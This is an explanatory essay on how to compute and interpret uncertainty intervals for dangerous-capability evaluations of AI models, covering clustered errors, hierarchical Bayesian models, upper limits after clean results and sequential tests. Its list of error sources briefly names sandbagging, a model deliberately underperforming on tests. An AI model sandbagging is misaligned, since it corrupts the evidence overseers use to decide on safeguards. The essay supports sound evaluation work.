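# Uncertainty Intervals for Dangerous-Capability Evaluations of AI Models

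## What the interval is supposed to contain

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or making a biological weapon. The result is usually a number, such as the share of tasks the model solved or how much better people did with the model than without it. That number comes from a limited set of tasks and attempts, so it has some error, and some evaluators report it with an uncertainty interval, for example "30%, with a 95% interval of 18% to 45%". The calculation behind the interval usually covers something much narrower than what the model can do, although readers will naturally take the interval to be about the model's ability.

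### Who runs the tests, and what hangs on a score

Developers test their own models before release. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and independent organisations such as the nonprofit METR also test some of them. The tests vary a lot in cost and realism. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that one common approach is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. A developer can also test for a "bottleneck", a skill, such as laboratory technique, whose absence experts believe keeps most people from causing the harm. The most direct tests simulate a long stretch of an attack. Novices attempt the steps with or without the model, and the evaluators compare how often each group succeeds.

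The score matters because developers have tied decisions to it. A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a developer or regulator has said stronger safeguards are required. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 12 developers' policies, most of which compare test results with such thresholds. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote that policy in February 2026, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that such frameworks had by then become a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

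Developers write their thresholds in words, and no test measures them directly. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI links this definition to tests by choosing "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached the level. A group of company leaders then weighs the scores alongside the other evidence. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" set low enough to leave a safety buffer before a model reaches the critical level.

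OpenAI's model Astra shows how such a judgement goes. On August 7, 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra had. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes a perfect score on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, results on a newer set of 20 vulnerabilities that OpenAI built because the model might have seen the older ones in training, and expert-led tests in which Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system. *Path to Astra* attaches no interval to any of this. (OpenAI is also rewriting the framework itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).)

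AI tests in general often lack uncertainty intervals. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, describes a review of benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov.

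### Confidence, credible and prediction intervals

A confidence interval is a range computed from test data for a fixed true value, here the success rate. If an evaluator repeated the whole test many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate. The 95% describes the method's performance over many repetitions, because any single interval either contains the true rate or does not. A credible interval does give a probability that the true rate lies in that single range. To compute one, the evaluator has to state a prior, a description of which success rates seemed plausible before the test, and the probability holds only if one accepts that prior.

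Both of these concern a fixed quantity that nobody observes, whereas a prediction interval concerns a future observation, such as the score on the next test. *PIE* (2025), a paper on estimating how well language models perform on open-ended tasks, defines it as a range within which the score will fall with a specified probability. A prediction interval is wider than a confidence interval from the same data because it must allow for random variation in the next score as well as error in the estimate.

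Coverage is the share of cases in which a method's intervals contain the outcome. A method is calibrated if its coverage equals the stated level, so that its 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. One interval is not enough to check this, and even ten provide only a weak test. If a method's true coverage is only 70%, at least nine of ten intervals will still contain the outcome about 15% of the time, making the method look like it has 90% coverage. This makes calibration hard to check in AI safety, where the record is short. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper on the assumptions behind safety testing, observed that evaluators had no track record of forecasting capabilities and might see few generations of models before dangerous ones arrived.

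Calibration is also not enough. An evaluator who gives "0% to 100%" for nine models and a range that is sure to be wrong for the tenth achieves exactly 90% coverage without providing any useful information about the models. Even an honest evaluator can get an uninformative interval from a small test. If a model solves 10 of 20 tasks in one attempt each, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%, which is usually too wide to show whether the model has crossed a threshold. Intervals should therefore be judged on width as well as coverage. The interval score does this by penalizing both wide intervals and misses.

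### Twelve tasks out of forty

In a hypothetical evaluation, a model attempts 40 cybersecurity tasks once each and solves 12, or 30%. The developer decided beforehand that a score of 50% would be a warning sign.

A common confidence interval for a success rate is the Wilson interval. It contains every true rate p for which the observed 30% lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/40). This interval runs from about 18% to about 45%. A credible interval is nearly the same if its prior treats all success rates as equally likely. The warning level of 50% lies outside both intervals.

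Now suppose the evaluator wants to predict the model's score on 40 new tasks of the same sort. Both the old sample and the new one contribute error, so the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores is roughly √(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/40 + 1/40)), or 10 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a rough 95% prediction interval of 10% to 50%. The upper end now reaches the warning level, though the data and the model are the same.

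### What an interval might be for

The evaluator may want to know what would happen if someone ran the same test again, how the model would do on the wider population of tasks from which these 40 came, or what it could do under the best elicitation, meaning the best available prompts, tools, computing power and further training. She may also want to draw conclusions about a later model or about an outcome in the world. An interval that is valid for one of these targets can be badly wrong for another.

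Even the Wilson interval can be far too wide for a rerun on the same 40 tasks. Suppose the model always solves 8 of the tasks, never solves 24, and solves each of the other 8 half the time, for an average of 12. On a rerun it would solve between 10 and 14 tasks about 93% of the time, but the Wilson interval for a score of 12 covers 7 to 18. The evaluator would have to repeat the runs to discover this, because one success on a task doesn't show whether the model always solves it or got lucky. But the resulting range of 25% to 35% would be much too narrow if she published it as the model's success rate on hacking tasks in general, because it leaves out the variation that comes from which tasks were chosen for the test.

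*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) calls these two quantities benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Its analysis uses data from 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, explains that the usual calculation, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but an overly wide one for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark without clear evidence that they differ on similar questions. According to NIST, evaluators often do not make clear which quantity they are estimating. Inferring generalized accuracy also requires the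 tasks to resemble a random draw from the population, which is doubtful for 40 tasks chosen because they were easy to build and grade.

Neither the confidence interval nor the prediction interval accounts for weak elicitation. Suppose a second team gives the same model a better scaffold (the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts) and it solves 22 of the same 40 tasks. That is 55%, which is above the warning level and outside both intervals. If the first team had used 4,000 tasks and seen 1,200 successes, its Wilson interval would have narrowed to about 29% to 31%, leaving the second team's score even further outside it. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test drew out of a model and what a better-resourced attempt could draw out. It biases the first team's estimate downward, and a larger sample does not remove that bias.

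OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving room for better techniques or giving a result an expiry date, since new methods may appear months after launch. How much elicitation is enough depends on the danger. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for misuse, evaluators need to elicit the capabilities that a malicious person could, which may be feasible if evaluators have access that the public lacks. For a model that might cause harm on its own, evaluators would have to come close to its true limit, and Barnett and Thiergart saw no way at present to justify a claim to have done so.

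Scores can change quickly from one model to the next. On one capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The first score is close to the 30% in the invented case, and the second is far above the top of that case's prediction interval. An interval for the next model has to account for how models differ, which can't be estimated from runs of a single model. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) attempts this for ordinary benchmarks by using the scores of models already tested, such as the smaller members of the Qwen 2 family, to build prediction intervals for an untested model.

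Outcomes in the world are even further from what an evaluation measures. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial put 153 people in a wet laboratory and found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage procedure. That trial used models from mid-2025, and its result does not show that the effect is zero. Still, even a carefully made interval around the advantage in writing protocols would have been no guide to the advantage in the laboratory. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) draws the same distinction for METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. The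 time horizon describes performance on METR's own tasks, but readers may take it for skill at software development in general.

### Where the error comes from

The sources of error that matter for these tests are, roughly:

- Chance within a run: with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices, the model may solve a task it failed before.
- The choice of tasks: another 40 might have been easier or harder.
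- Prompt wording and answer format, which can shift a score though the ability is the same.
- Weak elicitation: poor tools, too few attempts or too little computing budget.
- Refusals, and sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance by the model.
- Contamination: the model met the test material in training.
- Poor proxies: success on the tasks may not track success at the harmful act.
- Time: new tools and techniques keep raising what an already released model can do.

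The Wilson interval in the invented case accounts only for chance within a run and the choice of tasks. People who work on the problem disagree about how to handle the other sources of uncertainty on the list. One view is that evaluators should compute the interval as well as they can from the test data and not claim that it covers anything more. Another is that only the upper side matters for safety, so when a model fails the test, the evaluator should report a one-sided upper limit on the model's success rate. A third approach, conformal prediction, sets the interval's width from the size of past errors, assuming that future cases resemble past ones. In a fourth, human forecasters state intervals for the outcome of interest, and a scoring rule is used to grade them once the outcome is known.

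## Intervals computed from the test results alone

An evaluator can estimate two of these errors, chance variation within a run and the choice of tasks, from the test results. On one view, she should get those two right before attempting anything harder. The best reason is that anyone can check her method. A statistician can invent a model whose true success rate is 30%, simulate thousands of tests of it, and count how many of the resulting intervals contain 30%. Nobody can do that for an interval meant to allow for next year's tools. The calculation also gives a developer little room to bias the result, since two people with the same data and formula get the same interval. And an interval for a harder target also has to allow for sampling error, so the work is still useful if one of the other views is right.

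Without an interval, a decision about a threshold can depend on noise. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer that becomes concerned once a model answers 25% of a test's questions correctly. Few people would call a score of 24.9% harmless and one of 25.1% dangerous, but a score alone gives no guidance in close cases. If the test had 400 questions, a 95% interval around a score of 25% would run from about 21% to 29%.

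### The standard error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out for language model tests the methods that other sciences use to analyse experiments. Miller, who works at Anthropic, noted that developers usually put the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead was more than chance. The starting assumption is that a test's questions are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The standard error measures how far the average score from such a draw typically falls from the average over the whole population. For n independent pass-or-fail tasks and an observed success rate p:

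SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × SE

The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores is roughly normally distributed. For the invented model that solved 12 of 40 tasks, the standard error is 7.2 percentage points and the interval is 16% to 44%, close to the Wilson interval of 18% to 45%.

Repeated attempts help, up to a point. Miller splits the squared standard error into two parts:

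SE² = (variance between tasks + average variance between attempts at the same task)/n

Running each task K times divides the within-task part of the variance by K and leaves the between-task part unchanged. If the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two attempts per task cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Reducing it further requires more tasks. The evaluator also has to average the attempts at each task before computing the standard error. Treating 40 tasks with ten attempts each as 400 independent results makes the interval too narrow.

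Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to steady the score. At a lower temperature, a model that got one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another right 40% of the time may always get the first right and the second wrong. Its results then stop varying between attempts but vary more between questions, which in Miller's example triples the part of the variance that repeated attempts cannot remove.

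### Tasks that come in groups

The formula above fails when tasks are related. Reading tests often ask many questions about one passage, and a cybersecurity test may include several tasks on the same target system. A model that fails one of them is then more likely to fail the others, so each extra task tells the evaluator less than a fresh one would. The clustered standard error adds a term for this:

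SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different tasks i and j in the same group. If scores within groups are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. If the scores within each group are always identical, each group counts as a single observation.

The correction can be large. Miller applied it to Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test in which 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems translated into several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H.

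Suppose the 40 invented tasks came in ten groups of four, and the model solved every task in three groups and none in the other seven. The score is still 30%, but the standard error doubles to 14.5 points. The interval then runs from about 2% to 58%, which includes the 50% warning level that the simple interval excluded.

Even the sample size can be unclear. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who gives the example of a test with 3 topics, 150 questions, 10 samples per question and one trained model. Sanders wrote that OpenAI measures error bars internally, but attributed their absence from publications partly to convention and laziness.

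### Two models on the same tasks

When a new model and an older one have attempted the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract one score from the other on each task and treat the differences dᵢ as a single sample:

SE(difference) = √(Var(d)/n) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

The correlation r measures how strongly the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. It is usually positive, because a task that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. When r is positive, the paired interval is narrower than one that treats the two scores as independent.

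The same method works for comparing two ways of eliciting one model. In the invented case, a second team with a better scaffold solved 22 of the 40 tasks, a gain of 25 points. If those 22 included all 12 that the first team solved, the paired 95% interval for the gain is about 11 to 39 points, compared with 4 to 46 if the evaluator ignores the pairing. If the second team instead solved 15 tasks that the first team had failed, but failed 5 that the first team had solved, the paired interval is barely narrower than the unpaired one. The evaluator needs task-by-task results to tell these cases apart.

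A paired comparison on a small test can still miss large differences. In one of Miller's examples, an evaluator needs about 970 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. In another, with 198 questions, the smallest reliably detectable difference is 13.2 points with one attempt per question and 7.5 with ten. The same formula gives about 30 points for 40 tasks with one attempt each. So if a new model shows no significant difference from a safe predecessor on 40 tasks, that is weak evidence that the new model is safe too.

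### Small tests and scores near zero

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, so they require many tasks. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well intervals perform with fewer tasks. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

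The approximation fails when the success rate is near 0 or 1. If a model solves none of its tasks, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as though the evaluator were certain that the model could never succeed. With one, two or three successes out of 40, the lower end falls below zero. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in real results from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and a mathematics contest with 15.

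An average over all success rates understates the problem for dangerous capabilities, where the rate that matters may be low. If the true rate is 5%, a model fails all 40 tasks about 13% of the time, and the normal interval's coverage is about 87%. If the true rate is 2%, that coverage drops to about 55%. The Wilson interval's coverage is about 95% in both cases.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely. If a model solves S of N tasks, the posterior distribution of its true success rate is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), and the 95% credible interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. The coverage of the older "exact" Clopper-Pearson interval never falls below the stated level, but the interval is wider than it needs to be. The bootstrap, which recomputes the score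 on many random resamples of the results, gives an interval of zero width when every result is a failure, because every resample then contains only failures.

For grouped tasks and paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues found that only their Bayesian methods reached the stated coverage on small tests. For grouped tasks, the Bayesian method had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same statistical model and priors that it used. For single scores, they also tried true rates that did not match the prior, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the normal ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran new simulations for tests of 15 to 100 items, some with data resampled from real benchmarks. Arawjo also recommends Wilson for single success rates and strongly advises against the bootstrap below 100 items. For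 paired pass-or-fail results, however, Bonett-Price, a simple adjusted formula, had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method.

### HiBayES and partial pooling

Luettgau and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, built HiBayES for tests that are small, expensive and nested. A single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so an evaluator may have fewer than 20 results per test. Those results also sit at several levels: attempts at a task, tasks within a benchmark, and benchmarks within a domain such as coding, often with several AI models attempting all of them. HiBayES fits one statistical model to all the levels together. In its simplest example, with domains indexed by j:

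correctⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

log(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)) = θⱼ

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The first line describes how many of the nⱼ tasks in a domain the AI model solves. The second converts the success rate to the logit scale, which has no upper or lower limits. The third treats the abilities θⱼ in different domains as draws from a shared distribution with average μ and spread σ. Because the domains share a distribution, results in one inform the estimate for another. This is called partial pooling, and it moves each domain's estimate towards the common average, further when the domain has little data or when σ is small. *What are the most important statistical ideas of the past 50 years?* (2020) traces the idea to Laplace and Gauss, and animal breeders were using it by the 1950s.

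In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its success rate at 47% on coding, with a 95% interval of 44% to 49%, and 84% on reasoning, with a 95% interval of 83% to 85%. A raw average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them were about reasoning, whereas the overall HiBayES estimate was midway between the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues argue that ordinary standard errors are misleadingly narrow here, but they compare bars of one standard error with 95% intervals. The ordinary 95% interval for coding is about 44% to 50%, almost the same as the HiBayES interval. With thousands of questions, the hierarchical model changes the overall estimate much more than the estimate for either domain.

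In the second example, GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two benchmarks according to both HiBayES and conventional tests. HiBayES also gave an interval for each model on each benchmark, which showed that the gap was much larger on one benchmark than on the other.

The third example is closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation. Four AI models attempted each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for agents, ten times at each setting. On most tasks a model either always succeeded or always failed. An ordinary binomial model fits such results badly, so Luettgau and colleagues used a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate. It predicted the data better. They found that more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty but did not help o1 on the hard tasks.

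Later work supports modelling this extra variation. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found that standard approaches substantially underestimated uncertainty on a mathematics contest and an agent benchmark, although the ranking of the agents hardly changed. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares HiBayES-style hierarchical models with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. The hierarchical models' estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a wet-laboratory trial of novices, applied this kind of model to a dangerous capability, pooling results across five laboratory tasks and allowing for differences in participants' skill.

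A Bayesian interval requires a prior, which can determine the result on a small test. Luettgau and colleagues reply that evaluators state their priors openly, so others can criticise them, and that evaluators usually know something in advance, such as that a hard test will produce low scores. They recommend using mild priors and checking before fitting the model that these imply plausible results. Bowyer and colleagues are more cautious and use priors that favour no particular success rate, because a stronger prior may be arbitrary and introduce bias.

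Their caution looks justified in the HiBayES examples. In the first, the prior for σ implies that domains typically differ by only a few percentage points. The prior had little effect there because the data covered thousands of questions. But if a model scored 20% and 80% in two domains with 20 tasks each, the same prior would pull both estimates to within about five points of 50%. This is a serious fault for safety, because an evaluator needs to notice a model that is weak at most steps of an attack but very good at one. She should refit the statistical model with a wider prior and report the unpooled scores next to the pooled ones.

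### Bars of one standard error

A correct standard error can still mislead readers when it is drawn as an error bar. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo complains that when AI developers draw error bars at all, the bars usually extend one standard error either side of the score. Under the normal approximation, such a bar contains the true value about 68% of the time, but readers treat it as nearly certain to do so. For 12 successes out of 40, the bar would run from 23% to 37%, about half the width of the 95% interval.

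Labels often don't help. Arawjo found that Scale AI's leaderboard called its bars only a "range", and that Anthropic described a resampling method without saying whether the bars were standard errors or confidence intervals. Epoch AI labelled its bars as standard errors, but only in some views of the data. METR was the one exception Arawjo came across, with labelled 95% intervals for its time horizon. (METR computes them with a hierarchical bootstrap.)

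Comparing bars by eye is unreliable even when the bars are wider. If two equally able models have independent scores with equal standard errors, their one-standard-error bars will fail to overlap about 16% of the time by chance. Their 95% bars will fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time, so two 95% bars can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant at the 5% level. A chart meant to compare two models should show the interval for the paired difference.

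### The errors these methods leave out

The main objection is that even a perfectly computed interval doesn't account for weak elicitation, later models or real-world harm. Simulations also can't confirm that the interval holds for similar tasks, because they assume the tasks were drawn at random. Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, makes the related point in *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* that repeating a computation from different starting points gives only an approximate lower bound on one part of the uncertainty.

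Supporters of computed intervals can reply that evaluators should state the other errors separately. If an evaluator widens "18% to 45%" to "18% to 70%" because she suspects weak elicitation, readers can't tell how much of the width came from the data and how much from her suspicion, and nobody can check the interval's coverage by simulation. She would do better to report 18% to 45%, say which tools and budget the model had, and add that a second team with a better scaffold reached 55%. If a third team scores higher, she can add that result without changing the rest of the report.

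The interval can also account for some of these errors once someone measures them. Evaluators often use another AI model to grade answers, and this grader may be biased. Arawjo corrects for this with prediction-powered inference, in which people regrade a random sample of the answers and the evaluator adjusts the score by the average difference between their grades and the grader's. Suppose the grader passes 40% of all answers, and people pass 8 percentage points fewer than it does on the regraded sample. The basic correction gives a score of 32%, with an interval that also reflects the uncertainty in the 8-point difference. The correction is still needed when the grader and people agree closely. In Arawjo's simulations of scores on a five-point scale, the risk of a false finding was highest for several measures when agreement was around 0.8 to 0.9, which researchers usually call "almost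 perfect".

The reply is convincing as a rule for reporting, because it separates what others can check from what they can't. But it depends on readers taking in the caveats as well as the interval, and the interval is much easier to quote. Someone also has to combine the interval and the caveats before deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the evaluator doesn't, company leaders must, and they probably know less about how the test could have gone wrong.

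## Upper limits when a model fails the test

A developer who releases a model because it did badly on a dangerous-capability test is claiming that the model lacks the capability or succeeds too rarely for it to matter. Only the upper end of an interval bears on that claim, which is why to report a one-sided upper limit, the highest success rate that is plausible given the results. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* likewise requires a capability evaluation, by definition, to produce an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment.

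The best argument for reporting an upper limit is that it puts the burden of proof on the evaluator. An evaluator is more likely to find "no sign of the capability" in a small test than in a large one, because the model has fewer chances to succeed. Reporting an upper limit reverses the incentive to keep tests small. After ten failures in ten runs, the limit is 26%, which is too high to be reassuring, and the evaluator can lower it only by running the model more times.

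### Three divided by n

Suppose a model has the same probability p of succeeding on every run, and the runs are independent. It then fails all n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical paper on interpreting trials in which nothing went wrong.

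If a model fails all 50 runs, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 5.8%. If it fails all 300 runs, the limit is 1.0%. If the true rate were above the limit, the model would have had a more than 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The Bayesian calculation that treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand gives almost the same limit, 5.7% for 50 runs. A single success in 50 runs raises the exact limit to 9.1%.

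People may use a released model far more often than the evaluator did, so an upper limit of 1% can still allow many successes. At a true rate of 1%, 5,000 attempts would produce about 50 successes, and 300 attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. To keep the chance of any success in 10,000 attempts below 5%, the true rate would have to be under about 5 in a million, and the evaluator would need about 584,000 runs without a success to show that. In general, she needs about 58 times as many such runs as the number of attempts she wants to cover. That is feasible for short prompts that a program can grade, but not for a simulated cyberattack that takes a model hours.

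### Ten tasks run five times

An evaluator might run each of ten tasks five times, see 50 failures, and report the 5.8% limit. That limit is correct for the model's average success rate on those ten tasks, but not for tasks of that kind in general, because five runs of one task are not independent draws from the wider population of tasks. If a model that fails a task once would always fail it, as on most GAIA tasks, the evaluator has only ten independent observations, and the limit is 26%. The 5.8% limit also doesn't apply to each task separately, since five failures on one task are compatible with any success rate up to 45%.

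Most tests fall between these extremes. Kaur suggests dividing the number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the 50 runs are equivalent to about 17 independent runs, which gives an upper limit of roughly 16%. Because the design effect is only an approximation, Kaur recommends using a beta-binomial model to calculate the limit itself. Both methods require a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from the data when every run fails. The evaluator has to estimate it from other AI models that solve some of the tasks, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1.

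The same problem arises when a human expert attacks a model. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, has in Kaur's terms run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or seed. Published results can also be ambiguous about the unit. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a harmful response from Claude 2, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur computes a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts, but the share of harmful responses, which matters more to users, cannot be calculated from the published figures.

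### Statistical power and when to stop

An evaluator can turn the upper limit into a test. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start from a safety threshold p₀ and ask when an evaluator may conclude that the true success rate is below it. Such a test can wrongly clear a model whose rate is p₀ or higher, or fail to clear a model whose rate is acceptably low. Its power is the probability that it clears the low-rate model.

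If the threshold is a 5% success rate, an evaluator who allows no successes needs 59 runs, because a model at the threshold then has just under a 5% chance of never succeeding (0.95⁵⁹). With fewer runs, she cannot clear even a model that never succeeds. Even 59 runs give her little power, since she would clear a model with a true success rate of 1% only 55% of the time. If she plans 124 runs and allows up to two successes, the power rises to 87%, while the risk of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold stays at 5%.

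Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting a capability's absence were underpowered. The evaluations were too small to support that conclusion at the thresholds their own policy claims implied. An upper limit printed beside each result would have made this obvious. The models may still have lacked the capabilities.

If the evaluator keeps running attempts until the upper limit looks low enough, the limit's guaranteed error rate no longer holds. Suppose the evaluator clears the model if it has no successes after 59 runs, at most one after 93, or at most two after 124, continuing only when the previous check fails. Each check alone would clear a model with a true success rate of 5% at most 5% of the time, but the three together clear it about 9% of the time.

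A sequential test allows for these repeated looks. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses, such as true success rates of 1% and 5%. The evaluator starts with a ratio of 1, multiplying it by 0.99/0.95 after each failure and by 0.01/0.05 after each success. If the ratio reaches 20, she concludes that the rate is below 5%. If it falls to a lower boundary, she stops without clearing the model. A model that never succeeds is cleared after 73 runs, and each success adds 39 to the number of failures required. Setting the lower boundary at 0.13 guarantees at least the same 87% power as the fixed test with 124 runs, so a model that never succeeds needs about 40% fewer runs. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also report up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

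The guarantee follows from Ville's inequality, which *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to AI agents, uses for a similar test of an agent's rate of harm. If the true rate is 5%, the ratio behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. The chance that this fortune ever reaches 20 dollars is at most one in 20, however often anyone checks. The runs need not be independent, but if the model is unsafe, the probability of success on each run, given all earlier results, must stay at or above the threshold. Repeated runs of the same task can violate that condition, because a failure makes the next failure more likely. For evaluators who want an interval instead of a verdict, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) constructs confidence sequences, which keep their stated coverage whenever the evaluator stops.

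Testing many capabilities raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. If a model is exactly at the threshold on ten capabilities and the evaluator tests each separately at the 5% level, she will wrongly clear at least one of them about 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by ten, which raises the number of clean runs needed per capability from 59 to 104. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a version based on the Simes correction, which is less strict when several results are strong. But a developer needs no correction if she releases the model only when all ten tests clear it. That decision is wrong only if at least one capability is present, and the test for that capability had at most a 5% chance of missing it.

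### How far one clean result can shift belief

An upper limit shows which rates the evaluator can rule out, but not how much her opinion of the model should change. Kaur addresses this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. For a clean result on n prompts the ratio is

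Λ = [(1 − p_unsafe)/(1 − p_safe)]ⁿ

Kaur usually sets the safe rate at half the unsafe rate, because halving is the improvement that safety reports claim most often. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the unsafe rate is 1%, a clean result on AdvBench divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nearly 14. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, the same result multiplies those odds by only 0.77, which lowers a 50% probability that the model is unsafe to about 43%. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift in the odds that a single result can produce within a given testing budget.

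These are the numbers of independent clean trials that Kaur calculates for each standard of evidence:

| Unsafe rate | Odds halved | Odds cut tenfold | Odds cut a hundredfold | Clean result less than 5% likely at the unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 29,956 |

Kaur then compared eight evaluation suites of 250 to 2,100 items with these requirements. Seven have the 299 prompts needed for a harm rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce a clean result on AdvBench 59% of the time and on the largest suite 12% of the time. Showing that a new model is safer than an old one is even harder. The suites have between 15% and 59% power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and reaching 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts per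 model.

The audit is mainly about sample sizes. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and the suites measure different things. XSTest, for example, mostly checks whether models refuse harmless requests. The ceiling also depends on what counts as safe. If a safe model is one that never produces the harm, the ratio for a clean AdvBench result at an unsafe rate of 0.1% is 0.59 instead of 0.77. But no reasonable definition of "safe" would make a few hundred prompts informative about a harm that occurs once in 100,000.

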